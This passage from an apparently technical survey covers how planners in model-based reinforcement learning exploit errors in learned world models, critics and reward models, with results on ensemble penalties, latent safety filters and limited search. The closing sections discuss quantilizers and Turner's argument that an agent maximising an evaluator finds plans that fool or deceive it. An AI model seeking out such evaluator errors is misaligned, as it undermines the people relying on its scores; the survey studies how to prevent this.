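MOPO's penalty did nearly as well as the others at the top of the table, so the predicted deviations evidently also grow where the model is wrong. LOMPO's penalty was almost useless on the cheetah, but it was designed for latent states, where it may work better. Every penalty that worked did much worse on the cheetah once a policy had exploited the model, so checking a penalty only on recorded data would have overestimated how well it worked.

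Errors in a rollout came in spikes, and the predictions often recovered afterwards, which is an argument for penalising single steps instead of ending the rollout. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested how well the penalties detect the worst steps. When spikes were defined as the worst 1% of steps, the ensemble's standard deviation was higher on a spike than on an ordinary step 93% of the time. Its average precision was only 0.25, where a perfect detector scores 1 and a random one about 0.01, so a threshold low enough to catch most spikes would mostly flag ordinary steps.

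The penalties detected wrong predictions better than they detected unfamiliar states. In one Hopper rollout, the model made a large error close to its training data and accurate predictions far from it. A policy can therefore leave the training data with little penalty where the model generalises well. A method that penalises every rare action would not allow this.

### Rollout length and penalty weight

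The original MOPO experiments chose both λ and the rollout length from the values 1 and 5. Lu and colleagues tried rollouts of up to 50 steps, a much wider range of λ, up to 15 models and six kinds of penalty. These are average scores over D4RL's 12 running datasets:

| Settings | Average score |
|---|---|
| MOPO, original choices | 34.2 |
| One setting for all datasets, with 20-step rollouts | 49.0 |
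| The better of two settings for each dataset | 57.8 |
| A separate search for each dataset | 65.2 |

The single setting used the ensemble's standard deviation and adjusted λ automatically during training. The separate searches took about 200 GPU hours per dataset and chose values of λ from 0.21 to 39 and rollouts of 5 to 47 steps. On Hopper's medium-expert data, the score rose from 24.9 to 105.8 with the type of penalty MOPO uses, a λ of 39 and 43-step rollouts, but scores on two cheetah datasets did not improve.

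Tuning therefore mattered more than the differences between the better penalties. The longer rollouts are also consistent with the later results of Ni and colleagues. But a separate search for each dataset again requires scores from the real environment, so the score of 49.0 is the better guide to expected performance on a new task.

### Mistakes that all the models share

Networks that learn from the same recordings can all make the same mistake. Suppose a ridge on the table, which the recordings never show, stops the cube completely, and the five models predict movements of 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1 cm. For a true outcome y and an average prediction μ̄,

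average of (μᵢ − y)² = (μ̄ − y)² + variance of the μᵢ.

Here that is 9.004 = 9 + 0.004. Disagreement measures only the 0.004, so the penalty is close to zero. Adding more networks of the same kind would not help. Search makes this worse because the penalty removes bad plans on which the models disagree but leaves those on which they are wrong in the same way.

Recent measurements suggest that shared errors are common in latent world models. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) compares five versions of one model, trained from different random seeds. Disagreement among them had a rank correlation of 0.678 with prediction error when the actions came from a policy for the task, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. The predicted futures also moved towards the training data and away from the actual outcomes, which could explain why the models make the same errors. Combining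 disagreement with a score for closeness to the training data ranked errors better than disagreement alone.

*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports similar results for world models built on frozen image features, in a task with a movable block. Ten steps into a rollout, unfamiliar actions raised the error in the predicted physical state from 38 to 99 pixels, a factor of 2.6, but raised disagreement by a factor of only 1.2. By step 50, disagreement was lower for unfamiliar actions than for familiar ones. Disagreement ranked the physical errors no better than the number of steps since the start did. In another test, an unexpected shove increased the error 11-fold and left disagreement unchanged. This isn't really a fault of the ensemble, since the shove was not yet part of its input, but it means low disagreement can't rule out outside disturbances.

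Disagreement was more informative in a model of a robot's physical state. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a penalty like MOPO's to train policies for real robots. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.605 between disagreement and error in a robotic world model of this kind. The correlation was still at least 0.582 among predictions the same number of steps into a rollout, so disagreement did not just measure elapsed time. Within a single rollout the correlation fell to 0.419, which means disagreement was better at identifying bad rollouts than at finding when a rollout went wrong.

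The size of the disagreement did not match the size of the error. If the disagreement were always a tenth of the error, multiplying the penalty weight λ by ten would correct the mismatch. But if the ratio varies from state to state, a λ that is right for one state is too small or too large for another, and MOPO's guarantee fails wherever the penalty is too small.

*UNIQ* uses conformal calibration to address the problem of scale for ensembles of critics. Such methods generally compare estimated uncertainty with actual errors on held-out data, then enlarge the estimates until they cover a chosen share of the errors, such as 95%. Dynamics models could be calibrated the same way, but the 95% coverage would apply only to steps like those in the held-out data. A planner searches for unusual steps with high scores, and the remaining 5% of errors may be concentrated among those steps.

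## Uncertainty estimates in latent rollouts

Most of the penalties in the previous section compare predictions of physical quantities such as joint angles and speeds. An agent that works from camera images can compare only latent states, and uncertainty is harder to measure in a learned latent space.

### Why latent disagreement is hard to read

Latent distances have no fixed unit, because stretching the latent space doesn't make the predictions any worse. If training doubled every latent state, the variance among five models' predictions would quadruple, and a penalty weight of 1 would act like a weight of 4. Stretching only some directions would change which disagreements count most, so disagreement about the colour of the table might outweigh disagreement about the position of the gripper.

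The latent space also changes while the encoder is training, so an uncertainty threshold that suits the first hour of training may be far too high or too low in the tenth. Offline methods can train the encoder first and then freeze it, but an online agent such as TD-MPC2 keeps updating its encoder.

A world model can also predict a familiar latent state in an unfamiliar situation. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on images of a small car that had to avoid two obstacles. The images never showed the car entering one of them. When the model simulated the car driving into that obstacle, the next predicted image showed the car somewhere safe. A check on the predicted latent state alone would detect nothing unusual, and novelty scores miss adversarial plans for the same reason. In a related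 test, a safety monitor that scored how common a latent state was in the data detected only 56% of the unsafe states. Scoring the latent state together with the action raised this to 87%.

Many latent world models draw part of each state at random. If the gripper hides the cube from the camera, a good model should predict several possible positions. The spread among sampled latent states therefore reflects both real randomness and gaps in what the model has learned.

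### LOMPO

The first major attempt to carry MOPO's reward penalty over to camera images was LOMPO, by Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models*. It trains one encoder and several latent dynamics models. For each step of a training sequence, it picks one of these models at random, which keeps them all in the same latent space and costs no more than training a single model. The policy then learns from recorded steps and an equal number of imagined ones, with the imagined reward

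r̃ = (average predicted reward) − λ × Var[log Tᵢ(z′|z, a)],

where Tᵢ(z′|z, a) is the probability density that model i gives to the sampled next state z′, and the variance runs over the models. Stretching the latent space changes every model's log-density by the same amount, so this penalty doesn't depend on the unit of distance.

The penalty grows very steeply with disagreement between the models. Suppose three models predict a single latent number, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the sampled value is 2.0. If their means are 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, the variance of the log-densities is 0.06. If the means are 1, 2 and 3, it is 556. Ten times the disagreement makes the penalty 10,000 times as large, so one value of λ can hardly suit both cases.

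Rafailov and colleagues compared LOMPO with a similar latent method that had no penalty and with behavioural cloning, which simply imitates the recorded actions. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. The first three rows are averages over three datasets:

| Task | LOMPO | No penalty | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 80.8 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| Robot claw turning a screw | 90.5 | 86.5 | 21.5 |
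| Robot hand turning a pen | 91.2 | 1.8 | 44.6 |
| Door, medium-expert data | 95.7 | 0.0 | 72.2 |
| Door, expert data | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.4 |

The penalty was necessary for success with the pen and with the door when the data was mixed, but it hardly mattered for the claw. The expert-only recordings of the door had too little variety to train useful dynamics models.

LOMPO also worked on a real robot arm that had to close a drawer. The training data were 1,000 trajectories from an earlier project, and the reward came from a classifier trained on 200 labelled images. In 24 of 25 trials the arm hooked the handle and pushed the drawer, and in 19 it closed the drawer fully. The method without a penalty never succeeded. Rafailov and colleagues suspect that the remaining failures happened because the classifier labelled a slightly open drawer as closed. LOMPO's penalty measures the uncertainty of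 the dynamics models, so it does not protect against such errors in the reward.

### The offline DreamerV2 baseline

For V-D4RL, Lu and colleagues added a simpler penalty to DreamerV2. A latent state in DreamerV2 has a deterministic part, which serves as memory, and a random part, which the model draws from a set of categories. Seven networks predict the logits, the raw numbers that determine the probabilities of these categories. The reward falls by

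λ × Σ (μₖ − μ̄)²,

where μₖ is the prediction of network k and μ̄ is the average over the networks. Lu and colleagues left out the average predicted variance because they found it uninformative. But logits have a scale problem of their own, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two networks can therefore disagree about the logits while making the same prediction.

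These are the average V-D4RL scores over the walker and the cheetah:

| Dataset | Offline DreamerV2 | LOMPO | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 | 17 | 1 |
| Mixed | 59 | 36 | 21 |
| Medium | 26 | 30 | 46 |
| Medium-expert | 27 | 26 | 53 |
| Expert | 8 | 10 | 79 |

Both latent methods did well on varied data and very badly on expert data. More expert data hardly helped. With five times as many recordings, offline DreamerV2's score rose from 4.8 to 7.1 on the walker and from 10.9 to 11.3 on the cheetah.

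The uncertainty penalty can be too low on states unlike the training data. Lu and colleagues took walker states from a random policy and measured the penalty under models trained on different datasets. The model trained only on expert walking should have been the least certain about these states, but its average penalty was 0.262, compared with 0.341 for the model trained on medium data. They suspect that the ensemble misses part of the uncertainty because it predicts only the random part of the latent state. All seven networks receive the same deterministic memory as input, so an error in that memory may not make them disagree.

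The penalty also didn't make long rollouts safe. DreamerV2 normally imagines 15 steps, but in offline training this lowered scores by 16% on average compared with 5 steps. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to exploitation of the model. They didn't test the baseline without its penalty, but Sims and colleagues still needed the penalty in their later version with RAVL.

### Truncating rollouts at a frozen threshold

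Uncertainty estimates can also set the length of a rollout. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) uses them this way while training the world model, before there is any policy. The model predicts the physical state of a four-legged robot up to 32 steps ahead. It has one shared recurrent network and five output heads, and the variance among the heads' predictions measures the model's epistemic uncertainty.

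The threshold is the disagreement at the second predicted step, measured after a warm-up phase as the median over ten training iterations and averaged over at least three training runs. It is 0.081 and then stays fixed. From the fourth step on, a rollout ends as soon as the average disagreement reaches this threshold. As the model improves, the heads' predictions stay close for longer, so the rollouts lengthen without a hand-written schedule. A fixed threshold makes sense here because the robot's state has fixed units. In a latent space that is still changing, the same number could gradually become meaningless.

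The method matched the accuracy of fixed 32-step training with 72% fewer rollout steps. After training, its error on 160-step predictions was 0.389, compared with 0.429 for fixed 32-step rollouts and 0.458 for fixed 8-step rollouts.

Monte Carlo dropout, which needs only one network, worked less well. It repeats each prediction ten times with a random subset of the network's units switched off and measures the spread. When it switched off 10% or 40% of the units, the spread stayed above the threshold and the rollouts stayed at the four-step minimum. At 80% the rollouts lengthened, but the model was less accurate than the one with five heads.

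In an ablation of the uncertainty estimate, Zymla and colleagues recorded the rollout lengths from an adaptive run and replayed them in a new run that ignored disagreement. The new model was just as accurate, so the benefit comes from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them later. Disagreement is a convenient way to find a good schedule, but it doesn't have to identify which individual predictions are wrong.

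The better training schedule made no clear difference to the policies that Zymla and colleagues then trained in the model with a MOPO-style penalty. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated returns but also lowered the imagined reward. They took this set-up from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, which, by their account, reports that a policy trained offline can outperform the policy that collected its data on real robots. The released code covers only online training, so they had to rebuild the offline version. On their recordings, the released world model predicted no better than a constant average.

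### Disagreement among critics at the end of a plan

The methods above measure the ignorance of dynamics models. PL-MPC, the planner that *Beyond Policy Alignment* introduced in September 2026, measures the ignorance of the critics at the last latent state of each plan. It replaces the usual value Q there with

Q − η(u) × u, where η(u) = 0.5 / [1 + e^(−(u − m)/s)].

Here u is the standard deviation of the predictions from the slowly updated copies of the critics, and m and s are running averages of the recent mean and spread of u. Because critics predict returns, u is measured in units of return even if the scale of the latent space changes.

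In the earlier example, the critic gave the end of the push an inflated value of 4, so the push scored 5.63 and beat the grasp at 5.18. Suppose m = 1 and s = 0.5, and the critics' disagreement is 1 for the grasp and 3 for the push. The penalties are then 0.25 and 1.47. The grasp scores 5.00 and the push 4.55, so the planner correctly chooses the grasp. The penalty never exceeds half a standard deviation, so it is much milder than taking the minimum over ten critics. Neither method helps when the grasp misses but the world model predicts a held cube.

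PL-MPC changes only the planner's scores in this way and leaves the critic's training targets alone. It also makes two changes to training: the targets include rewards from several steps, and the policy prior imitates actions from successful episodes more strongly. The ablation removed one change at a time on two tasks for a simulated humanoid, with three training runs each:

| Version | Balancing, average return | Hurdles, average return |
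|---|---|---|
| TD-M(PC)², the starting point | 98 ± 18 | 199 ± 13 |
| PL-MPC without the critic penalty | 206 ± 63 | 296 ± 21 |
| Full PL-MPC | 387 ± 255 | 466 ± 200 |

The penalty seems to help, but runs vary so much that the size of the benefit is uncertain. The experimenters also picked these two tasks because PL-MPC had improved most on them. Across 13 humanoid tasks, the full method beat TD-M(PC)² on eight and did worse on five.

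On a real robot arm that had to fit a wrench over a nut, PL-MPC succeeded in 23 of 31 trials and TD-M(PC)² in 19. With two unfamiliar sizes of nut, the counts were 17 and 14 out of 30. Differences this small could be due to chance, and the trials didn't separate the effects of the three changes. The robot received the objects' positions from a tracking system, so the trials didn't test the penalty on latent states learned from images.

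### Planning over a belief about the environment

Disagreement between models shows that they can't all be right, but not which one is. Data from the current episode can help settle that. RefPlan, the method in *Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses a recurrent encoder to turn the states, actions and rewards so far into a normal distribution over a latent vector m. This vector describes how the environment behaves, so the distribution represents uncertainty about the dynamics. The states themselves remain ordinary joint readings. The planner draws up to 16 values of m, searches for a good plan under each one, and averages the plans.

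If the best plan moves the cube left of an obstacle in half of the sampled environments and right of it in the other half, the average plan pushes the cube into the obstacle. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among the sampled plans may be better in such cases.

RefPlan starts from a policy that another offline method has trained. In one test, the policy came from CQL and D4RL's medium-expert data, but the robots started in states from the random dataset. LOOP, the older planner for comparison, penalises variance across an ensemble and holds no belief about the environment:

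| Robot | Policy, usual start | Policy, unfamiliar start | With LOOP | With RefPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 111.4 | 84.2 | 90.0 | 89.4 |
| Cheetah | 98.3 | 71.8 | 85.5 | 85.9 |
| Walker | 108.9 | 65.0 | 86.0 | 92.6 |

Most of the recovery comes from planning itself, since LOOP recovers nearly as much on two of the three robots. When Jeong and colleagues gave LOOP 16 times as many samples to match RefPlan's computation, RefPlan led by 10.4 points on one walker dataset and by 0.1 to 3.6 points on five others. RefPlan also keeps an ensemble-variance penalty, so these tests don't show whether a belief could replace such a penalty.

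The belief should matter most when the environment changes. On a steep slope that the cheetah had never trained on, RefPlan's return was 6,238 and LOOP's was 3,245. On a gentle slope, the returns were 2,435 and 2,363.

### Keeping imagined data out of the critic

*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Jeong, Shin and colleagues, October 2026) presents PLATO, a method for families of related tasks, such as a walker on floors with different friction. An encoder infers a latent task code from a few recorded steps, and the policy acts on the state and this code. A floor more slippery than any in the training range produces a code that the policy was not trained on.

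PLATO therefore pushes known codes outward from their average and imagines short rollouts for the new codes. An ensemble predicts the next physical state and the reward. Each imagined step then counts in the policy's training with weight

w = 1 / (1 + λu),

where u is the variance among the ensemble's predictions. In one family of tasks, u averaged 0.000067 on familiar tasks and 0.00088 on unfamiliar ones. With λ = 1,000, chosen here for illustration, the weights would be 0.94 and 0.53.

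By default the critic trains only on recorded steps. Jeong and colleagues prove that in the worst case, imagined data can shift the critic's values by at least

γβε / (1 − γ),

apart from ordinary estimation error, where β is the imagined share of the training data and ε bounds the model's error in the transition probabilities. With γ = 0.99, half of the data imagined and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 0.5. The result shows that such cases exist and doesn't mean that imagined data usually do this much harm.

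In the ablations, training the critic on imagined steps as well lowered returns on unfamiliar tasks relative to the default in all six environments tested, and so did removing the weight w. Returns fell most where the tasks differed in their dynamics. In another test, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.55 with how hard a task was for an ordinary agent, compared with −0.02 for distance in the latent space.

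PLATO uses the critic's values at imagined states and new task codes to improve the policy, but the critic has never trained on those inputs because imagined data is kept out of its training. The weight on each step reflects only the uncertainty of the dynamics and reward models, so a step that the critic overrates still gets full weight when the ensemble's uncertainty is low.

### Latent safety filters

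A safety filter monitors another policy and takes over when an action looks dangerous. Latent safety filters learn a critic whose value is negative if the robot can no longer avoid failure. They train the critic on rollouts from a world model, so if the model predicts a safe outcome for a dangerous action, the critic overestimates how safe the action is.

UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues built, treats ignorance itself as a failure. After training the world model, they train a separate ensemble to predict its next latent state. They measure uncertainty as

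u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each distribution),

where H is entropy, a measure of randomness. If two models both give a grasp a 50% chance, both terms are 0.69 and u is zero. If one model is sure of success and the other of failure, u is 0.69. This separates disagreement from randomness, and rescaling the latent space doesn't change it.

A threshold calibrated on held-out recordings decides when u is too high, and the filter's critic learns to avoid such steps as it avoids known failures. These are the results, in per cent, for a simulated arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack:

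| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 |
| No uncertainty estimate | 68 | 30 | 1 |
| Conservative critic (COMBO) | 47 | 41 | 12 |
| Variance among predicted means | 54 | 18 | 28 |
| UNISafe's measure | 72 | 20 | 8 |

Variance prevented slightly more failures but far more often stopped the arm from finishing. Penalising the critic's values without measuring the model's uncertainty worked less well. COMBO didn't reduce failures, and CQL reduced them only to 33%.

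Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, using 720 recorded trajectories for training. They replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with a filter that did not account for uncertainty. The calibration guarantees that the filter rarely flags familiar steps by mistake, but not that it detects unfamiliar steps or that predictions for familiar steps are right.

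In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) found a case where UNISafe's measure fails. They trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's predictions still agreed almost everywhere, because its training data didn't include the zone, and the car hit an obstacle.

Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one that the encoder infers from the next image. It keeps a record of these errors and draws a ball around the next prediction, large enough to cover most of them. The filter then uses the lowest safety value anywhere in the ball. To set the radius, it adjusts a target miss rate α after every step:

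α ← α + λ(0.1 − miss),

where miss is 1 if the last error fell outside the ball and 0 otherwise, and 0.1 is the desired long-run rate. With λ = 0.05, one miss lowers α from 0.1 to 0.055, which enlarges the ball, while a step without a miss raises it only to 0.105. In the slippery zone the errors grew, the ball expanded, and the filter steered away in time. Cao and Bansal report fewer failures than with earlier latent filters, both in simulation and on hardware.

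Observed errors can reveal a mistake all the models share, which disagreement between the models can't. But the robot has to encounter the error first, so the method can't detect a bad prediction for an action the robot has never tried.

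## Limits on how far the planner may search

Most of the remedies so far change the score, but a planner can also keep the score and search less. In the example with 1% off-distribution plans, the critic was equally inaccurate with 50 plans and with 10,000, but only the larger search nearly always led to a bad choice. The simplest limit is to stop CEM after a few iterations. Other methods restrict which plans the planner considers, or how strongly it favors the highest-scoring ones.

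### Proposals from a policy prior

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) presents LOOP and the simpler bound on lookahead given earlier. In LOOP, as in TD-MPC2, the critic learns the value of a policy network while the planner controls the robot. LOOP reduces this mismatch by keeping the planner close to the policy, whereas TD-M(PC)² keeps the policy close to the planner.

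LOOP looks for the distribution over plans with the highest average score, subject to a limit on how far it may differ from the policy's own proposals. The solution gives each plan a weight proportional to

(prior probability of the plan) × e^(score/η),

where a looser limit means a smaller η. Take the case where the critic overrates the end of the push, so that the push scores 5.63 and the grasp 5.18. Suppose the policy proposes the grasp 80% of the time and the push 20%. With η = 1, the grasp still gets 72% of the weight. With η = 0.1, it gets only 4%. The prior can outweigh a small error in the scores, but it would outweigh a small true advantage just as easily.

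On the simulated walker, LOOP learned poorly when ordinary CEM replaced this procedure. Sikchi and colleagues also added the planner to two offline methods, CRR and PLAS, and raised their D4RL scores by an average of 15.91% and 29.49%. On medium data, CRR's score rose from 65.7 to 85.8 on Hopper but only from 41.1 to 41.5 on the cheetah. The offline version also subtracts a penalty for disagreement among dynamics models, so these scores don't show how much the limit on search contributed. *Improving RL with lookahead* (Sikchi, 2022) lists as an open question how to reduce the mismatch without tying the planner to the policy.

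MuZero uses its policy prior inside a tree search. At each imagined position, it tries the action with the highest value of

Q + c × π × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the action's estimated value, π its prior probability, N the number of visits to the position and n the number of times the search has tried the action. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly with N. After 49 visits, an untried action with a prior probability of 60% gets a bonus of about 5.3, and one with a probability of 1% gets 0.09. The position needs about 4,700 visits before the unlikely action's bonus reaches 1, so the prior delays such actions without forbidding them.

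In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues found that guiding the search with the policy prior keeps it where the model is more accurate. They trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three games and compared predicted with true rewards for every possible sequence of four or eight actions. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger its model's error on that sequence. In CartPole, a search guided by the prior produced rollouts with smaller errors than a search that treated all actions as equally likely.

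Without the prior, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. These experiments used random rollouts in the model instead of the critic's values, so the result concerns errors in the world model, not the critic. In Breakout, the prior mattered no more when planning with the learned model than with the true dynamics, which suggests that the search problem itself was hard.

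The prior also limits what planning can find. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. A wider search in those models would probably not have found these policies.

### A penalty on unusual trajectories

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, let the planner draw any plan but penalise those that look unlike past experience. They add random noise to short stretches of recorded states and actions and train a network g to remove it. The planner then maximises

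predicted return − α × Σ ‖g(x) − x‖²,

where x is a short stretch of the imagined trajectory and Σ runs over all such stretches. The network changes familiar stretches only a little and moves unusual ones towards the data. Suppose the recorded commands for one motor have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The best denoiser then multiplies every command by 0.8. A command of 1 costs 0.04, and a command of 3 costs 0.36.

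Jing and Boularias added a novelty penalty to DINO-WM that scores only the predicted states. Here x includes the actions, so the penalty here can also apply to an ordinary action in a state where the robot never took it.

Boney and colleagues tested the penalty on the simulated cheetah with an ensemble of dynamics models and no critic. These are average returns over 15 episodes:

| Planner | No penalty | With penalty |
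|---|---|---|
| CEM | 10,955 | 12,967 |
| Gradient (Adam) | failed | 12,796 |

The standard deviations are around 3,000, so the gain for CEM is uncertain. The penalty clearly helped the gradient planner, because without it the planner's plans drove the simulator into unstable states. On CartPole, which has a single motor, neither planner exploited the model and the penalty changed little.

The penalty also discourages exploration. When Boney and colleagues used it while the agent was still collecting data, the cheetah learned to run within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten. Its final return was lower than the return that PETS, the same kind of planner without the penalty, reached after 300 episodes. They argue that a planner can't exploit the denoiser the way it exploits the dynamics model, because the denoiser directly learns which direction leads to more likely data,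 but they didn't test this separately.

### Using the model to judge proposals

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, propose a stricter limit, in which another network generates the plans and the world model only chooses among them. They worked with H-JEPA, a planner with several levels, where the upper levels choose subgoals and the lowest chooses motor commands. Each level adjusts its plans with up to 90 gradient steps to reduce the predicted latent distance to a goal. There is no trained critic, and the "critic" in the title is the world model, which judges the plans.

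In a maze task with a four-legged robot, plans from 720 saved states were executed after different amounts of search. The true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten search steps. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90, while the predicted error kept falling. The gap between the true and predicted errors grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

Liu and colleagues then gave the same model eight plans at a time from three sources and compared its ranking of them with the real outcomes. The flow network in the table was trained on recorded trajectories to propose actions that lead from a given state to a given goal.

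| Source of the plans | Rank correlation with true error | Best plan chosen | True error of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 |
| Flow network | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 |

Random choice among the eight winning plans would pick the best one 12.5% of the time, so the model could not rank the results of its own search. It ranked recorded actions most accurately, but those actions were chosen without regard to the goal and gave the worst outcomes. Part of this difference in accuracy may arise because eight winners of the same search resemble one another, and similar plans are hard for any model to rank.

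CriticJEPA has the flow network propose plans at every level and executes the one with the lowest predicted cost. Before this selection, an optional stage adjusts each proposal for a few gradient steps, with a penalty on the squared distance from the original. The table below gives compute in trillions of operations per maze episode. The block-pushing results are for a model with two levels.

| Planner | Maze, success | Maze, compute | Block pushing, success |
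|---|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA | 67.6% | 131.0 | 43.3% |
| One proposal, no choice | 44.7% | 0.25 | 34.7% |
| Choice among proposals | 78.7% | 1.62 | 52.0% |
| Choice after five gradient steps | 89.1% | 5.11 | 57.3% |

Using the world model to choose among proposals clearly helps here, since it beats executing a single proposal on both tasks. On the cube task, a single proposal already succeeded every time, so the success there is due entirely to the generator. With one maze model and a fixed number of proposals, the success rate was 84.0% without gradient steps, 94.7% with two and 90.7% with twenty.

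*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* also starts its search from a learned proposal. In one block-pushing example, CEM without a proposal reached a latent cost of 4.40, lower than the expert's 4.75, but its largest action was 2.32 times the expert's. The full method raised average success over four tasks from 77.5% to 94.8%, but it changed the scorer and optimiser as well as the starting point.

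### Quantilizers

A planner can also limit its search by not insisting on the best plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the AI safety institute, illustrates the problem of seeking only the best plan with an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't consider whether it might cause a crash. Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper describes an alternative called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of plans that are usually harmless, such as those a person might choose, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top share q. If q = 0.1, that is the best-scoring tenth.

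This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the quality of the score. The quantilizer chooses any plan at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If harm(a) is the harm from plan a and is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution.

In the worst case, all the harmful plans are among the highest-scoring plans. If random plans for the arm cause an average of 1 cent of damage, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most 10 cents on average.

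For the earlier example, in which 1% of plans were off-distribution and had a true return of −3, the results are:

| q | Upper limit on the chance of an off-distribution plan | Actual chance | Expected true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | −0.03 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.7% | 1.17 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 10% | 1.41 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 61% | −0.8 |

These figures stay the same however many plans the computer draws, unlike the results for a planner that takes the single best plan. But the designer still has to choose q, and can't tell from the scores that 0.01 is a good choice and 0.001 a bad one. The guarantee is also only as good as the base distribution. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as a theoretical tool more than a practical design.

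### Turner's argument against maximising an evaluator

Alex Turner has argued that some agents need a different design, not just a weaker search. Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, consider an AI whose only goal is to find the plan that some evaluator rates highest. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and any evaluator we can build is wrong about some of them. A search over all plans therefore finds plans that fool the evaluator. A smarter evaluator doesn't solve this if the planner becomes smarter too, because a planner that understands the evaluator can write plans to deceive it.

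Turner compares a child who wants to behave in ways his mother would rate as hard-working with a child who wants to work hard. As the first child becomes cleverer, he has a reason to look for ways to impress his mother without working, which the second child lacks. The second child may still compare a few plans and choose the one that looks best, so the argument does not rule out planning. Turner also asks which base distribution and which q would make a quantilizer produce mostly good plans.

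In the discussion of the essay, one commenter replied that planning is too useful to give up, and that if people are going to build AI systems that plan, someone has to find out how to do it safely. Another argued that a system that doesn't maximise would lose to a competitor that does. Turner answered that searching all plans is wasteful, because the agent must spend effort protecting its evaluator against plans it didn't need to consider.

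A more serious objection is that a limited search can still find bad plans. People consider only a few options at a time, yet some persuade themselves to join cults. Turner replied that the amount of risk matters, and that an agent that wants real results has reason to avoid plans that would mislead it. But the agent's values also come from training. If training gets them slightly wrong, the agent will search for plans that satisfy the wrong values, and it may see nothing misleading about them. The evaluator needs to be right only about the plans that the planner can find, not about every conceivable plan.

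Commenters also disagreed about softmax, which chooses plans at random but gives higher-scoring plans a higher probability, much as MPPI gives them more weight. One said that this avoids selecting for noise. Another pointed out that it makes little difference when one score is far above the rest. At a temperature of 1, a plan that scores 10 points more than another is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen.

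The robot experiments support Turner's claim that search finds an evaluator's mistakes. They also show that searching against an imperfect evaluator can help, since CriticJEPA did better by choosing among many proposals than by executing a single one. How far a planner can search before its choices get worse depends on the evaluator's errors on the plans the planner considers.

### Harder search with learned rewards

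Bakshi and Bose measured this for reward models trained on preferences. A person or a program compares two short clips of a robot and picks the better one, and the reward model learns to give that clip the higher total reward. In the main tests, Bakshi and Bose planned with the true simulator so that world-model errors could not affect the results.

At every step, MPPI draws 256 plans of 20 steps each by adding noise to the actions of a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behaviour. It weights each plan by e^(score/λ) and executes the first action of the weighted average. The gentle search below uses λ = 3 and the hard one λ = 0.01, which nearly always puts almost all the weight on the best-scored plan. "No search" means the plain average of all 256 plans. The table gives true returns:

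| Planner | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| No search | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Learned reward, gentle | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned reward, hard | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| True reward, hard | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

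With 500 labels, harder search lowered the return on the drawer task from 707 to 504, and the drawer stayed shut in 9 of 20 runs. With human labels, it stayed shut in all 20, although the cloned policy opened it every time. On Hopper, hard search did badly even with the true reward, because the robot often fell over after the 20-step plan ended.

The reward model trained on human labels had the highest held-out accuracy, at 0.97, although the person labeling the clips could not choose between them in 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but it never did when they left out the 55 close pairs and ordered the other 245 the same way. The planner has to choose among slightly different movements, and a reward model learns little about those from comparisons between obviously good and obviously bad clips. In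 a recorded failure, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

Results on labelled data could overstate or understate how well a model's scores tracked the true returns of the planner's proposals. The drawer model with 500 labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the proposals. For Hopper, the correlation was 0.08 on the labelled data and 0.66 on the proposals.

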